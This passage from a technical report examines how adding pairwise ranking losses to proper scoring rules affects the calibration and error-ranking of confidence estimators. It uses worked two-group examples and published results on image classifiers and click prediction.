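The proof starts by writing ranking regret as an average over pairs of inputs, in which each misordered pair counts in proportion to the difference between its true probabilities. An estimator can misorder a pair only if its errors on the two probabilities add up to at least that difference. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the two errors must add up to at least 0.2. Ranking regret is therefore at most the average absolute error in the stated probabilities, divided by r(1 − r). The average absolute error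 is at most the square root of the average squared error, and strong properness limits the average squared error to 2/λ times the loss regret.

For a model that is 70% accurate, a log loss regret of 0.001 guarantees an AUROC within 0.11 of the best possible, and a regret of 0.0001 guarantees one within 0.034. The guarantee is much weaker when errors are rare. For a model that is 95% accurate, a regret of 0.001 guarantees only an AUROC within 0.47 of the best possible, which is almost no guarantee. Guaranteeing an AUROC within 0.11 for this model would take a regret about 20 times smaller.

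These are worst cases, and Agarwal obtains a tighter bound when few inputs have nearly equal probabilities of being answered correctly. Under the general bound, cutting loss regret by a factor of 100 cuts the upper limit on ranking regret by a factor of 10. Under the most favourable version of Agarwal's condition, the same cut in loss regret lowers that limit by a factor approaching about 22.

No such bound runs in the other direction: an estimator with the best possible AUROC can still have an arbitrarily high log loss.

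### What a ranking term can still add

With unlimited data and a fully flexible estimator, adding a ranking term to log loss brings no benefit. Menon and Williamson prove that minimising the logistic loss gives the same score differences whether it is applied to single answers or to pairs, and the same holds for the exponential loss. *A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC* (2018) concludes that such results cast doubt on whether training on pairs is worthwhile. Any benefit to the ranking has to come from the ways real training departs from these ideal conditions.

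Limited capacity is one reason an estimator that minimises log loss can rank badly. Suppose an estimator computes log-odds as a weight w times a single feature, with no bias. The feature is 1 for group A and 2 for group B, the groups are equally common, and the model is right on 80% of A and 70% of B. Because both accuracies are above 50%, the weight that minimises log loss is positive, at about 0.62. It gives confidences of 0.65 for A and 0.78 for B. This ranks B above A even though the model is more accurate on A, and the AUROC is 0.43, which is worse than chance.

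The logistic ranking loss instead gives w = −0.54. A now scores above B, and AUROC rises to 0.57, the best possible for these groups. But the confidences are 0.37 and 0.25, far below the true 0.80 and 0.70. This estimator cannot get both the order and the level right, and the two losses trade them off in opposite ways. Adding a bias would remove the conflict, because −0.54 times the feature plus 1.93 equals the true log-odds for both groups. Most real estimators have a bias, but they can still lack the features or flexibility to represent the true log-odds.

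Limited data is another shortfall, and theory gives little guidance on it. Agarwal leaves open which distributions favour training on pairs and which favour training on single answers. Menon and Williamson trained linear models with both kinds of loss on four public datasets, averaging results over five random train-test splits. They mainly wanted to compare accuracy at the top of the ranking, and they tuned the models for average precision, but they also measured AUROC.

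| Dataset | Logistic loss on single answers | Logistic loss on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| housing | 0.760 | 0.728 |
| german | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| car | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between splits, and the largest favours single answers. The results show no consistent advantage for pairs, but they come from linear models on four small datasets and may not hold for a large network.

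A stronger argument concerns models that are rarely wrong. Suppose training begins with every answer at the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy r, and the estimator has a weight on some feature. Let Δ be the feature's mean over right answers minus its mean over wrong answers. The gradients for that weight are

log loss: −r(1 − r) · Δ

logistic ranking loss: −0.5 · Δ

Both gradients move the weight in the same direction, but only the log loss gradient depends on how common errors are. The ranking gradient is twice as strong as the log loss gradient at 50% accuracy, about 11 times as strong at 95%, and about 50 times at 99%. A ranking term can therefore help an estimator learn quickly from rare errors, but it does so by giving more influence to the few errors available, including any that graders labelled wrongly.

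Developers can get a similar boost without pairs by weighting log loss so that right and wrong answers count equally in total. If the model's accuracy, r, is above 50%, this lowers every log-odds value by ln[r/(1 − r)]. For a model that is 95% accurate, an answer with a 95% chance of being right would get a confidence of 50%. The shift is known in advance, so developers can add it back to restore the probabilities, at least if training has reached the minimum.

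## What happens when a ranking loss is added to a proper scoring rule?

If the true probabilities minimise both the proper scoring rule and the ranking loss, they also minimise the sum at any weight, and the ranking term does not harm calibration. Otherwise, adding the ranking loss usually moves the minimum away from the true probabilities. The new scores can still rank every input correctly, and so have the same AUROC, while overstating some probabilities and understating others. These results again assume unlimited data and an estimator that can assign any score to any input. Real training has further effects, some of which improve calibration by accident.

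### When the true probabilities survive

*Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proves, for models that predict clicks on advertisements, that only the true probabilities minimise the expected combined loss if they also minimise the ranking term. Any other scores have a higher expected proper loss and cannot have a lower ranking loss, so their total is higher. This holds even if many other scores also minimise the ranking term.

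A plain count of misordered right-wrong pairs meets this condition, but many of the substitutes that developers train on fail it.

The expected Brier score and log loss are flat at the true probabilities, so a tiny change in a confidence score barely affects either loss. If the expected ranking term slopes downhill there, a small step in that direction lowers the total loss, however small the term's weight. This is true of any convex ranking term that the true probabilities do not minimize. Reducing the weight shrinks the shift away from the true probabilities but does not remove it. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis, 2026) gives an example from survival analysis, where a ranking penalty makes the loss of a model called DeepHit improper.

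### A margin wider than the true gap

Return to the equally common groups A and B, with accuracies of 80% and 60%, and suppose fixed-direction pairs rank A above B. Adding a hinge loss to the squared errors of the two confidences gives

(p_A − 0.8)² + (p_B − 0.6)² + w · max(0, m − (p_A − p_B))

where w is the ranking weight and m is the margin. The calculations for these groups are original illustrations, not results from the literature.

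Let the margin m be 0.4, twice the true gap. While the gap between p_A and p_B is below m, the total loss is lowest where 2(p_A − 0.8) = w and 2(p_B − 0.6) = −w, so confidence in A rises by w/2 and confidence in B falls by the same amount. At w = 0.2, the gap reaches the margin and the hinge loss reaches zero. Increasing w beyond 0.2 has no further effect, because a wider gap would only add squared error.

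| Weight w | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2025 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 or more | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.62 |

At the highest weights, A is overconfident by 0.10 and B is underconfident by 0.10. Someone who accepts A's answers at 90% confidence expects one error in ten and gets two. Checking AUROC and the overall signed calibration gap would not reveal this problem. The overall gap is zero in every row because mean confidence is always 0.70, the same as overall accuracy.

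If the true gap is δ and the margin is wider than that, each confidence shifts by

½ · min(w, m − δ)

The ranking loss's weight limits how far the confidences move from the true probabilities when it is small, and the margin limits this when the weight is large. With a margin of 0.3, the confidences move no further than 0.85 and 0.55. With a margin of 0.2 or less, the true probabilities already satisfy the ranking loss, so the confidences don't move.

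A developer normally sets one margin for all pairs, although the true gap in accuracy varies from pair to pair. If the model is 70% accurate on both groups, a ranking loss with a margin of 0.4 and a weight of at least 0.4 still produces confidences of 0.90 for one group and 0.50 for the other.

The rule can also rank the less accurate group higher. If A is the 60% group and B the 80% group, a weight of 0.2 makes their confidences equal at 0.70. Any larger weight gives A the higher confidence, and AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.38.

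### Outcome pairs can compress the scores

With outcome pairs, the chances that only A's or only B's answer is right are still 0.32 and 0.12, so the ranking term becomes

w · [0.32 · max(0, m − d) + 0.12 · max(0, m + d)]

where d = p_A − p_B. On its own, this term is lowest at d = m. A margin above the true gap therefore stretches the scores, as before, but a margin below the true gap now compresses them.

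With a margin of 0.1, pairs in which only A is right have zero loss at the true gap of 0.2, but pairs in which only B is right have a positive loss that shrinks as the gap narrows. At w = 1 the confidences end up at 0.75 and 0.65, so A is underconfident and B is overconfident, the reverse of the errors from a wide margin.

A small margin is safe with fixed-direction pairs that point the right way, but not with outcome pairs. For outcome pairs, the hinge loss leaves both probabilities unchanged only if the margin equals the true gap, and with several groups, one margin cannot match every gap.

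### Log-odds and probabilities

The logistic loss on outcome pairs avoids this problem if it compares log-odds. On its own, it is lowest when every score equals the true log-odds plus the same constant, whatever that constant is. Log loss is lowest when the constant is zero, so the true probabilities minimise the sum. For A and B, the ranking term's gradient is zero at 0.80 and 0.60, whatever the term's weight.

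Applying the same loss to probabilities breaks this agreement. The ranking term is still minimised at a gap of 0.98, the difference between the true log-odds, so it pushes the confidences towards that gap even though the true probabilities differ by only 0.20.

The error is always in this direction. A gap in log-odds is at least four times the corresponding gap in probability, because the slope of the conversion from probability to log-odds, 1/(p(1 − p)), is never below 4. Multiplying the probability difference by a constant before applying the loss does not fix this. A multiplier of 4.9 would make the loss correct for A and B, but pairs of inputs with other accuracies need other multipliers.

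The table compares six ranking terms, each added at w = 1 to the same squared errors. All the hinge losses compare probabilities.

| Ranking term | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-direction hinge, margin 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | None |
| Fixed-direction hinge, margin 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Stretches |
| Outcome hinge, margin 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Compresses |
| Outcome hinge, margin 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Stretches |
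| Outcome logistic on probabilities | 0.835 | 0.565 | Stretches |
| Outcome logistic on log-odds | 0.80 | 0.60 | None |

Using log-odds is not enough if the pairs have a fixed direction, because the logistic loss then keeps falling as the gap widens and so has no safe margin. Adding this ranking loss to the two groups' log losses with a weight of 0.1 gives confidences of about 0.82 and 0.58.

Lyu and colleagues warn that their own logistic and hinge substitutes are not calibrated, because both reward overestimated gaps. Their losses multiply each pair's penalty by the difference in the value of the two outcomes. If all advertisers bid the same amount, adding the penalties for both orders of a pair reduces either loss to

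−σ · (p_i − p_j) · d

where p_i and p_j are the true click probabilities, d is the predicted difference and σ is a scaling constant. (This simplification is also an original derivation.) A larger predicted gap in the right direction always lowers this expression, so only the added log loss limits the exaggeration.

The scales of the two losses also determine whether mean confidence stays correct. In the squared-error example, the hinge loss moved the two groups' confidences equally far in opposite directions, which left the mean unchanged. If log loss replaces squared error and the hinge loss still compares probabilities, a weight of 0.2 and a margin of 0.4 give confidences of 0.828 and 0.551. Their mean is 0.689, slightly below the overall accuracy of 0.70. If the hinge loss compared log-odds instead, the mean would stay at 0.70, but an excessive margin would still distort the individual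 confidences.

### Inputs that appear only in the ranking term

In the two-group example, the proper scoring rule applies to both members of each pair. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who trained a vision-language probe, applied log loss and the Brier score only to the question with its real image. They used the probe's score for the copy with the image blacked out only in the ranking term.

A flexible estimator can then satisfy the margin without changing the real-image confidence score, unless the answer's true probability of being right is below the margin. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right and the margin is 0.3, the real-image score can stay at 0.80 while the blacked-out score takes any value up to 0.50. If the answer has a 20% chance of being right, even a blacked-out score of zero leaves the gap 0.1 too small, so the ranking term pushes the real-image score above 0.20, towards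 0.30.

A real probe uses the same weights for both images, so it may not be able to lower one score without affecting the other. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also weight log loss so that right and wrong answers count equally in total, which lowers the confidences of a usually accurate model. Adding the Brier score only partly corrects this. With a Brier weight of 1, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets about 59% confidence if the model's overall accuracy is also 70%. Any miscalibration in a probe trained with this loss could therefore come from the class weights as well as the ranking term.

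### A limit on the damage from small weights

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to bound how much a ranking loss harms calibration. It uses smooth calibration error, the strongest correlation between an estimator's errors and any gradually changing function of its score. This error is zero only when the estimator is perfectly calibrated.

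When an estimator is trained on squared error plus λ times a penalty, its smooth calibration error at the minimum of this combined loss is at most √λ under two conditions. Both concern adjustments after training that change each score by an amount that varies no faster than the score itself. No such adjustment may raise the penalty by more than 1, and every adjusted estimator must be one that training could have chosen. If the calibration error were above √λ, some adjustment would reduce squared error by more than it raised the weighted penalty, so the combined loss would not be at its minimum.

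A hinge loss on probabilities meets the penalty condition if its margin m is at most 1. The allowed adjustments never reverse the order of two scores, so a correctly ordered pair ends with a loss of at most m, and a misordered pair's loss rises by at most 0.5. Giving the ranking loss a weight of 0.01 relative to the average squared error therefore keeps smooth calibration error at or below 0.1. This application to ranking losses is original to this report.

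The limit can be very loose. In the fixed-direction example with w = 0.1, the weight relative to average squared error is 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.22. The actual smooth calibration error is 0.0075. (ECE is larger, at 0.05, because it does not require the function of the score to change gradually.)

### Estimators that are too simple

Minimizing a proper scoring rule is guaranteed to recover the true probabilities only if the estimator can represent them. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input feature. Half of the cases are negative, with feature values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with values spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, a case has a 50% chance of being positive. But logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve that rises through this range, so it is miscalibrated even with unlimited data and no ranking term.

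Limited capacity can also make log loss and the logistic ranking loss conflict, as in the earlier estimator with one weight and no bias. The table shows that estimator's confidences as the weight on the ranking loss grows.

| Ranking weight λ | Confidence in the 80% group | Confidence in the 70% group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here log loss averages over answers, and the ranking loss averages over all outcome pairs. At λ = 1, the order is still wrong and the more accurate group's confidence is further from its accuracy. The order becomes correct only when λ exceeds 5.25, and by then both groups' confidences are far too low.

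### Small samples and accidental improvements

With limited data, the proper scoring rule fits the accuracies in the sample, which may differ from the true ones. A ranking term can then move the scores closer to the true accuracies by accident.

Suppose the estimator trains on ten answers from each of the earlier groups, A and B, whose true accuracies are 80% and 60%. If nine of A's answers and five of B's happen to be right, squared error alone gives confidences of 0.90 and 0.50. Adding the outcome hinge loss with a margin of 0.1 and w = 1 moves them closer together, to 0.875 and 0.525. This reduces the true ECE from 0.10 to 0.075, whereas the same term made calibration worse with unlimited data.

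Fixed-direction pairs can help with the opposite error. If seven answers from each group are right, squared error alone gives both groups a confidence of 0.70. Adding a ranking rule that correctly puts A first, with a margin of 0.4 and a weight of 0.1, moves the confidences to 0.75 and 0.65. ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.05 because the rule, in effect, adds true information that the sample lacked. But raising the weight to 0.4 moves the confidences to 0.90 and 0.50, which brings ECE back to 0.10.

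If a confidence estimator starts out overconfident, a ranking term that compresses its scores can correct some of the overconfidence, while one that stretches them makes it worse. Good calibration after adding a ranking term therefore does not show that the combined loss is proper.

*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) extends the earlier bound to finite samples, for squared error with a standard penalty on the size of the fitted function. The bound grows with the penalty's weight, the estimator's flexibility, and the gap between the trained estimator's loss and the lowest achievable training loss. Another term depends on the number of examples, and with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence it alone is about 0.04. Even without a ranking loss, then, this kind of guarantee can fail to rule out a shift of a few percentage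 points.

### Results from search and advertising

*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) tested a combination of log loss and a softmax ranking loss for predicting whether documents were relevant to search queries. The softmax loss compares all the documents for a query at once, and is lowest when each score equals the logarithm of the document's probability of relevance plus a constant. Log loss is lowest when each score equals the log-odds. For two documents with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the softmax loss therefore favours a gap of 0.29 between their scores, while log loss favours a gap of 0.98. *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (Sheng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes this conflict as one score having to define two different probabilities.

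The table gives results for log loss alone, followed by log loss with the softmax term. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten results, and higher is better.

| Dataset | NDCG@10 | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K | 0.463 → 0.467 | 0.600 → 0.624 | 0.122 → 0.151 |
| Yahoo | 0.685 → 0.701 | 0.430 → 0.463 | 0.181 → 0.185 |
| Istella | 0.656 → 0.686 | 0.061 → 0.064 | 0.0275 → 0.0271 |

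Ranking improved and log loss worsened on all three datasets, while ECE worsened on two. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the ranking loss itself, because Bai and colleagues selected the models trained on log loss alone by their log loss, but selected the models trained on both losses by NDCG@10.

Lin and colleagues combined log loss with a ranking loss, the logistic loss on log-odds, which shares an optimum with it. They predicted advertisement clicks on a public dataset, reweighted so that clicks made up 3.3% of cases. Moving 30% of the total weight to the ranking loss improved AUROC from 0.8132 to 0.8139 and test log loss from 0.1215 to 0.1213. Log loss also fell on the training data, which suggests that the ranking loss helped the model fit the data as well as any effect it had on overfitting. Too much ranking weight made both measures worse, although at this click rate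 even a 90% share did better than log loss alone.

Adding the ranking term also improved calibration. With log loss alone, the model's low predictions were too low and its high predictions too high, and the ranking term reduced both errors. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger gradients on advertisements that nobody clicked. They also argue that the two losses are compatible because both raise predictions for clicked advertisements and lower them for unclicked ones. But the hinge loss on outcome pairs does the same and still moves the optimum, so this argument is not sufficient. The better explanation for why this mixture can improve both ranking and calibration is that its two losses share an optimum.

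Srey and colleagues used the same two losses but did not get stable calibration, even though the losses share an optimum. They suggest that pushing pairs apart distorted the probabilities that the network had learned from log loss. Combining the losses would not cause this distortion with unlimited data and a flexible network, so it probably arose because training departed from those conditions. One possible cause is that they decided when to stop training by AUROC on validation data, which does not measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

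## What did ranking losses do to calibration in image classifiers?

In the best-known experiments on image classifiers, adding a ranking loss improved both calibration and ranking. This fits the theory, because the original networks were badly overconfident and the loss tends to lower confidence on hard images. Methods with no ranking term often reduced calibration error as much or more, and at least one also ranked predictions better.

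### Ranking images by their training record

Moon and colleagues wanted confidence to rank images by their true probability of being classified correctly. That probability is unknown, and the final network's training results reveal little about it because the network classifies almost every training image correctly. Their Correctness Ranking Loss therefore approximates it with c, the proportion of epochs (passes through the training data) so far in which the network classified the image correctly. This proportion tends to be high for images of a whole object against a clear background and low for images showing only part of an object.

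For two images with confidences κᵢ and κⱼ, where cᵢ is larger than cⱼ, the loss is

max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (κᵢ − κⱼ))

The loss is zero when the two records are equal. It is a hinge loss on a fixed-direction pair, with a margin equal to the difference between the two records. The table shows the loss for two images with records of 0.9 and 0.6.

| Confidence in first image | Confidence in second image | Gap | Loss |
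|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The loss is zero when the scores equal the records, so the method avoids the distortion that comes from using one margin for every pair. But the loss is also zero when the two scores are further apart than the records, or when both are 0.5 too low. It only sets a minimum gap between scores, so log loss has to correct gaps that are too wide and pairs that are too high or too low together.

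The ranking term would do no harm if c were the true probability, but c is only a rough substitute. It includes results from early epochs, when the network was still poor, and from late ones, when it had largely memorised the images. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that c is not strictly a probability estimate, because successive results for one image are not independent.

### Why the loss lowers confidence

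Log loss alone eventually pushes confidence on almost every training image towards 1. Suppose an image has a record of 0.7, and both of its neighbours in the batch have a record of 1 and a confidence of 1. The neighbours' scores cannot rise any further, so the required gap of 0.3 can open only if the first image's confidence falls. If that confidence is p, the image's log loss plus its two ranking losses is

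−ln p + 2 · max(0, p − 0.7)

This total is 0.60 at p = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.36 at p = 0.7. With log loss alone, the minimum would be at p = 1. Moon and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it follows from their formula and the weight of 1 they used. It suggests that the ranking loss acts partly as a cap on confidence for images the network found hard to learn.

### The experiments

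Moon and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits. They trained each network for 300 epochs, with and without the ranking loss, and averaged the results of five runs. They did not tune the weight of the ranking loss.

They measured ranking mainly by AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Predictions are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident, and AURC is the average of the error rates among the accepted predictions after each step. Lower is better. In the five-answer example used earlier for AUROC, the right answers had confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the wrong ones had 0.8 and 0.3. The error rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so AURC is 0.30. If both wrong answers were ranked last, it would be 0.13.

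A more accurate classifier can have a lower AURC without ranking its predictions any better, because even a perfect ranking leaves some risk. Excess AURC corrects for this by subtracting the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy. In the example, excess AURC is 0.17.

The table gives results without the ranking loss, followed by results with it. AURC is multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy (%) | AURC | ECE (%) |
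|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.74 → 93.82 | 7.10 → 6.78 | 5.20 → 1.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.11 → 94.00 | 9.11 → 6.02 | 4.46 → 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.87 → 94.71 | 5.15 → 4.92 | 3.20 → 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 73.49 → 74.06 | 77.33 → 71.83 | 19.81 → 13.86 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 72.85 → 74.16 | 87.24 → 73.59 | 16.58 → 11.52 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 75.39 → 76.82 | 71.75 → 61.77 | 12.67 → 8.59 |
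| SVHN, VGG-16 | 96.20 → 96.55 | 5.97 → 4.47 | 3.15 → 0.88 |
| SVHN, ResNet-110 | 96.45 → 96.81 | 8.02 → 4.25 | 2.79 → 0.85 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | 96.40 → 96.61 | 7.70 → 4.47 | 2.51 → 0.85 |

AURC, excess AURC and ECE fell in all nine cases. Because excess AURC fell, better accuracy does not explain the whole improvement in AURC. But the sizes of the improvements in AURC and ECE were not closely related. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ECE fell by three-quarters, while AURC fell by about as much as it typically varied between runs.

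In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also tested this loss on CIFAR-10, with more mixed results. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who predicted clicks for JD.com.) For ResNet-110, AURC fell from 9.52 to 6.60, much as before, but accuracy dropped from 94.3% to 93.6%. For DenseNet, AURC barely changed, going from 5.66 to 5.71. They also tried a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Adding the ranking loss to two existing methods for such data made AURC slightly worse in both cases.

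### How much of the gain was relief from overconfidence?

Moon and colleagues report ECE but not the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy. They describe such networks as generally overconfident. If confidence was at least as high as accuracy in every bin, mean confidence was accuracy plus ECE. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, mean confidence would then be about 93% without the ranking loss and 88% with it, while accuracy was about 74% in both cases. Under this assumption, the ranking loss removed less than a third of the overconfidence.

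Methods without a ranking loss also reduced ECE. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 50 times, switching off random parts each time, and averages the results. Average early stopping averages the confidence of several copies of the network saved during training. The table compares them for VGG-16.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
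| Log loss only | 5.20 | 7.10 | 19.81 | 77.33 |
| Correctness Ranking Loss | 1.24 | 6.78 | 13.86 | 71.83 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.11 | 6.72 | 3.37 | 77.36 |
| Average early stopping, 10 copies | 1.61 | 7.15 | 7.42 | 72.25 |

On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout reduced ECE far more than the ranking loss did but left AURC unchanged, so a large calibration gain was possible without better ranking. The ranking loss has the practical advantage of needing only one network and one forward pass per image.

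The ranking loss had little effect on calibration in ensembles because averaging had already removed most of the miscalibration. Averaging the outputs of five ordinary networks reduced ECE to between 0.8% and 4.1%. When Moon and colleagues averaged five networks trained with a ranking weight of 0.5 instead, ECE differed by less than 0.3 percentage points in all nine cases. In single networks, the ranking loss had reduced ECE by 1.7 to 6.0 points.

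With a ranking weight of 1, the CIFAR-10 ensembles became better calibrated but worse at ranking. For ResNet-110, ECE fell from 1.12% to 0.72% while AURC rose from 4.01 to 4.58, and the other two architectures changed in the same way. Moon and colleagues suggest that the strong ranking term made the five networks too similar, which would reduce the benefit of averaging them.

The most useful comparison would have been with temperature scaling, which can correct general overconfidence without retraining. Moon and colleagues call it very effective but did not include it among the methods they compared, so their results do not show whether the ranking loss calibrates a network any better than this much simpler correction.

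### A ranking loss against other targets

In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) compared a ranking loss with other ways to train a confidence estimator. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, ConfidNet, to score its predictions.

ConfidNet's target is the true-class probability, the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. When a classifier makes a mistake, its chosen class may still have a high probability, but the correct class usually has a low one. With k classes, the prediction must be right if the true-class probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/k. The correct label of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet learns to predict this probability from the classifier's internal features, using squared error.

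Corbière and colleagues then replaced this loss with three alternatives that use only whether each prediction was right or wrong. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors, where higher is better.

| Loss | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on true-class probability | 50.72 | 49.94 |
| Log loss on right or wrong | 50.00 | 47.95 |
| Focal loss on right or wrong | 49.96 | 47.76 |
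| Ranking loss | 48.11 | 44.04 |

The ranking loss came last on both datasets. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the true-class probability carries more detail than a right-or-wrong label, which matters when the training data contain few errors. This cannot explain why the ranking loss did worse than log loss, which also used right-or-wrong labels.

This is evidence against training on a ranking loss alone. It covers only two datasets and does not include a mixture of log loss and a ranking loss, as in Moon and colleagues' method.

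The experiment also did not measure calibration, and ConfidNet's target, the true-class probability, would not produce calibrated scores even with perfect training. Suppose a classifier assigns 80% to one class and 20% to another, and these probabilities are correct. The expected true-class probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but the prediction has an 80% chance of being right. ConfidNet is therefore another case where training for good discrimination produces scores that differ from the true probabilities, even though it does not compare pairs.

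### Calibration methods that make errors harder to find

Improving calibration can also make confidence scores worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether popular calibration methods help a classifier detect its own mistakes. Most of these methods change how the network trains. Label smoothing, for example, sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

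For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, but AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered AUROC more, to 0.819, and more than doubled AURC. Similar harm occurred on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over 1.2 million images. But focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, cut ECE to 1.60% for the same network on CIFAR-10 and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907.

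Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm from label smoothing and mixup to lower confidence on correct predictions, whose scores then overlap more with those of incorrect ones. Average confidence can then match accuracy better even as correct and incorrect predictions become harder to separate. Label smoothing softens the target equally for easy and hard images. Correctness Ranking Loss lowers confidence mainly on images the model often misclassified during training, which may be why it could improve both calibration and ranking.

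In these experiments, temperature scaling fitted on held-out data made error detection slightly worse, and even the best temperature for the test images gave a negligible gain. Galil and colleagues, however, found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC, so its effect on ranking seems to depend on the networks.

The same team proposed a method for improving both properties without a ranking loss. It searches for flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect the loss. In the CIFAR-10 comparison that Zhu and colleagues report in *OpenMix*, this method had a lower AURC than Correctness Ranking Loss on all three networks (5.33 against 6.60 for ResNet-110), so good ranking does not require pairwise comparisons.

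### Training on selective risk

A more recent line of work starts from AURC itself. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, revised in January 2026, uses the fact that AURC can be written as a weighted average of each prediction's loss. If G is the share of predictions with a confidence no higher than a given prediction's, that prediction's weight is

−ln(1 − G)

The weight is 0.69 for a prediction in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile. Training on AURC therefore gives the most weight to the most confident predictions, whose exact order often matters little. The proposed loss stops the weight from rising further for predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. The loss depends on each prediction's rank, but it does not compare pairs or impose a margin.

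The table shows accuracy and ECE for five of the ten combinations of dataset and network, each averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Measure (%) | Log loss | AURC loss | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Accuracy | 94.47 | 93.05 | 92.40 |
| | ECE | 3.04 | 2.44 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-56 | Accuracy | 93.97 | 92.63 | 92.75 |
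| | ECE | 2.62 | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 74.37 | 75.40 | 74.69 |
| | ECE | 7.18 | 8.43 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-56 | Accuracy | 74.28 | 71.91 | 73.94 |
| | ECE | 7.10 | 4.88 | 2.32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin-Tiny | Accuracy | 85.36 | 82.35 | 84.07 |
| | ECE | 1.62 | 2.02 | 1.42 |

The capped loss gave a lower ECE than log loss in all ten combinations. On CIFAR-10 it also lowered the accuracy of all four networks, by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

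This study included temperature scaling, which Moon and colleagues did not. It measured class-wise calibration error, which averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency over all classes, not only the top one. For PreResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the error was 0.233% with log loss and 0.177% with the capped loss. After temperature scaling, the two were almost equal, at 0.179% and 0.175%. But for the same network on CIFAR-10, a large gap remained after scaling (0.592% against 0.335%). Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, can reproduce most of the calibration benefit of a special loss in one setting and little of it in another. The same could be true of Correctness Ranking Loss.

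### Pushing outliers below ordinary images

Some losses aim to lower confidence on outliers, which are images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. A network trained on cats and dogs should not be confident about a photograph of a bridge. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) trains on ordinary images together with a separate collection of outliers. For an ordinary image x with label y and an outlier x′, the total loss is the usual loss on x plus

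λ · L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y)

where f is the network's output and λ is a weight. Since this term can depend on both outputs, it can take the form of a margin loss, which penalises an outlier unless it scores far enough below the ordinary image.

The version that Zhu and colleagues tested in *OpenMix* does not compare pairs of examples. It trains the network to give every class the same probability on an outlier, which is 10% each with ten classes. Their results therefore show what can happen when training lowers confidence on outliers, but they do not measure the effect of a margin.

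The training outliers were 300,000 unrelated images. The table gives AUROC without outlier exposure, then with it. The first two columns of results show how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary images. The last column shows how well it separates ordinary images from outliers, averaged over six test collections.

| Network | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-100 | Outliers, CIFAR-10 |
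|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.901 → 0.900 | 0.849 → 0.838 | 0.899 → 0.980 |
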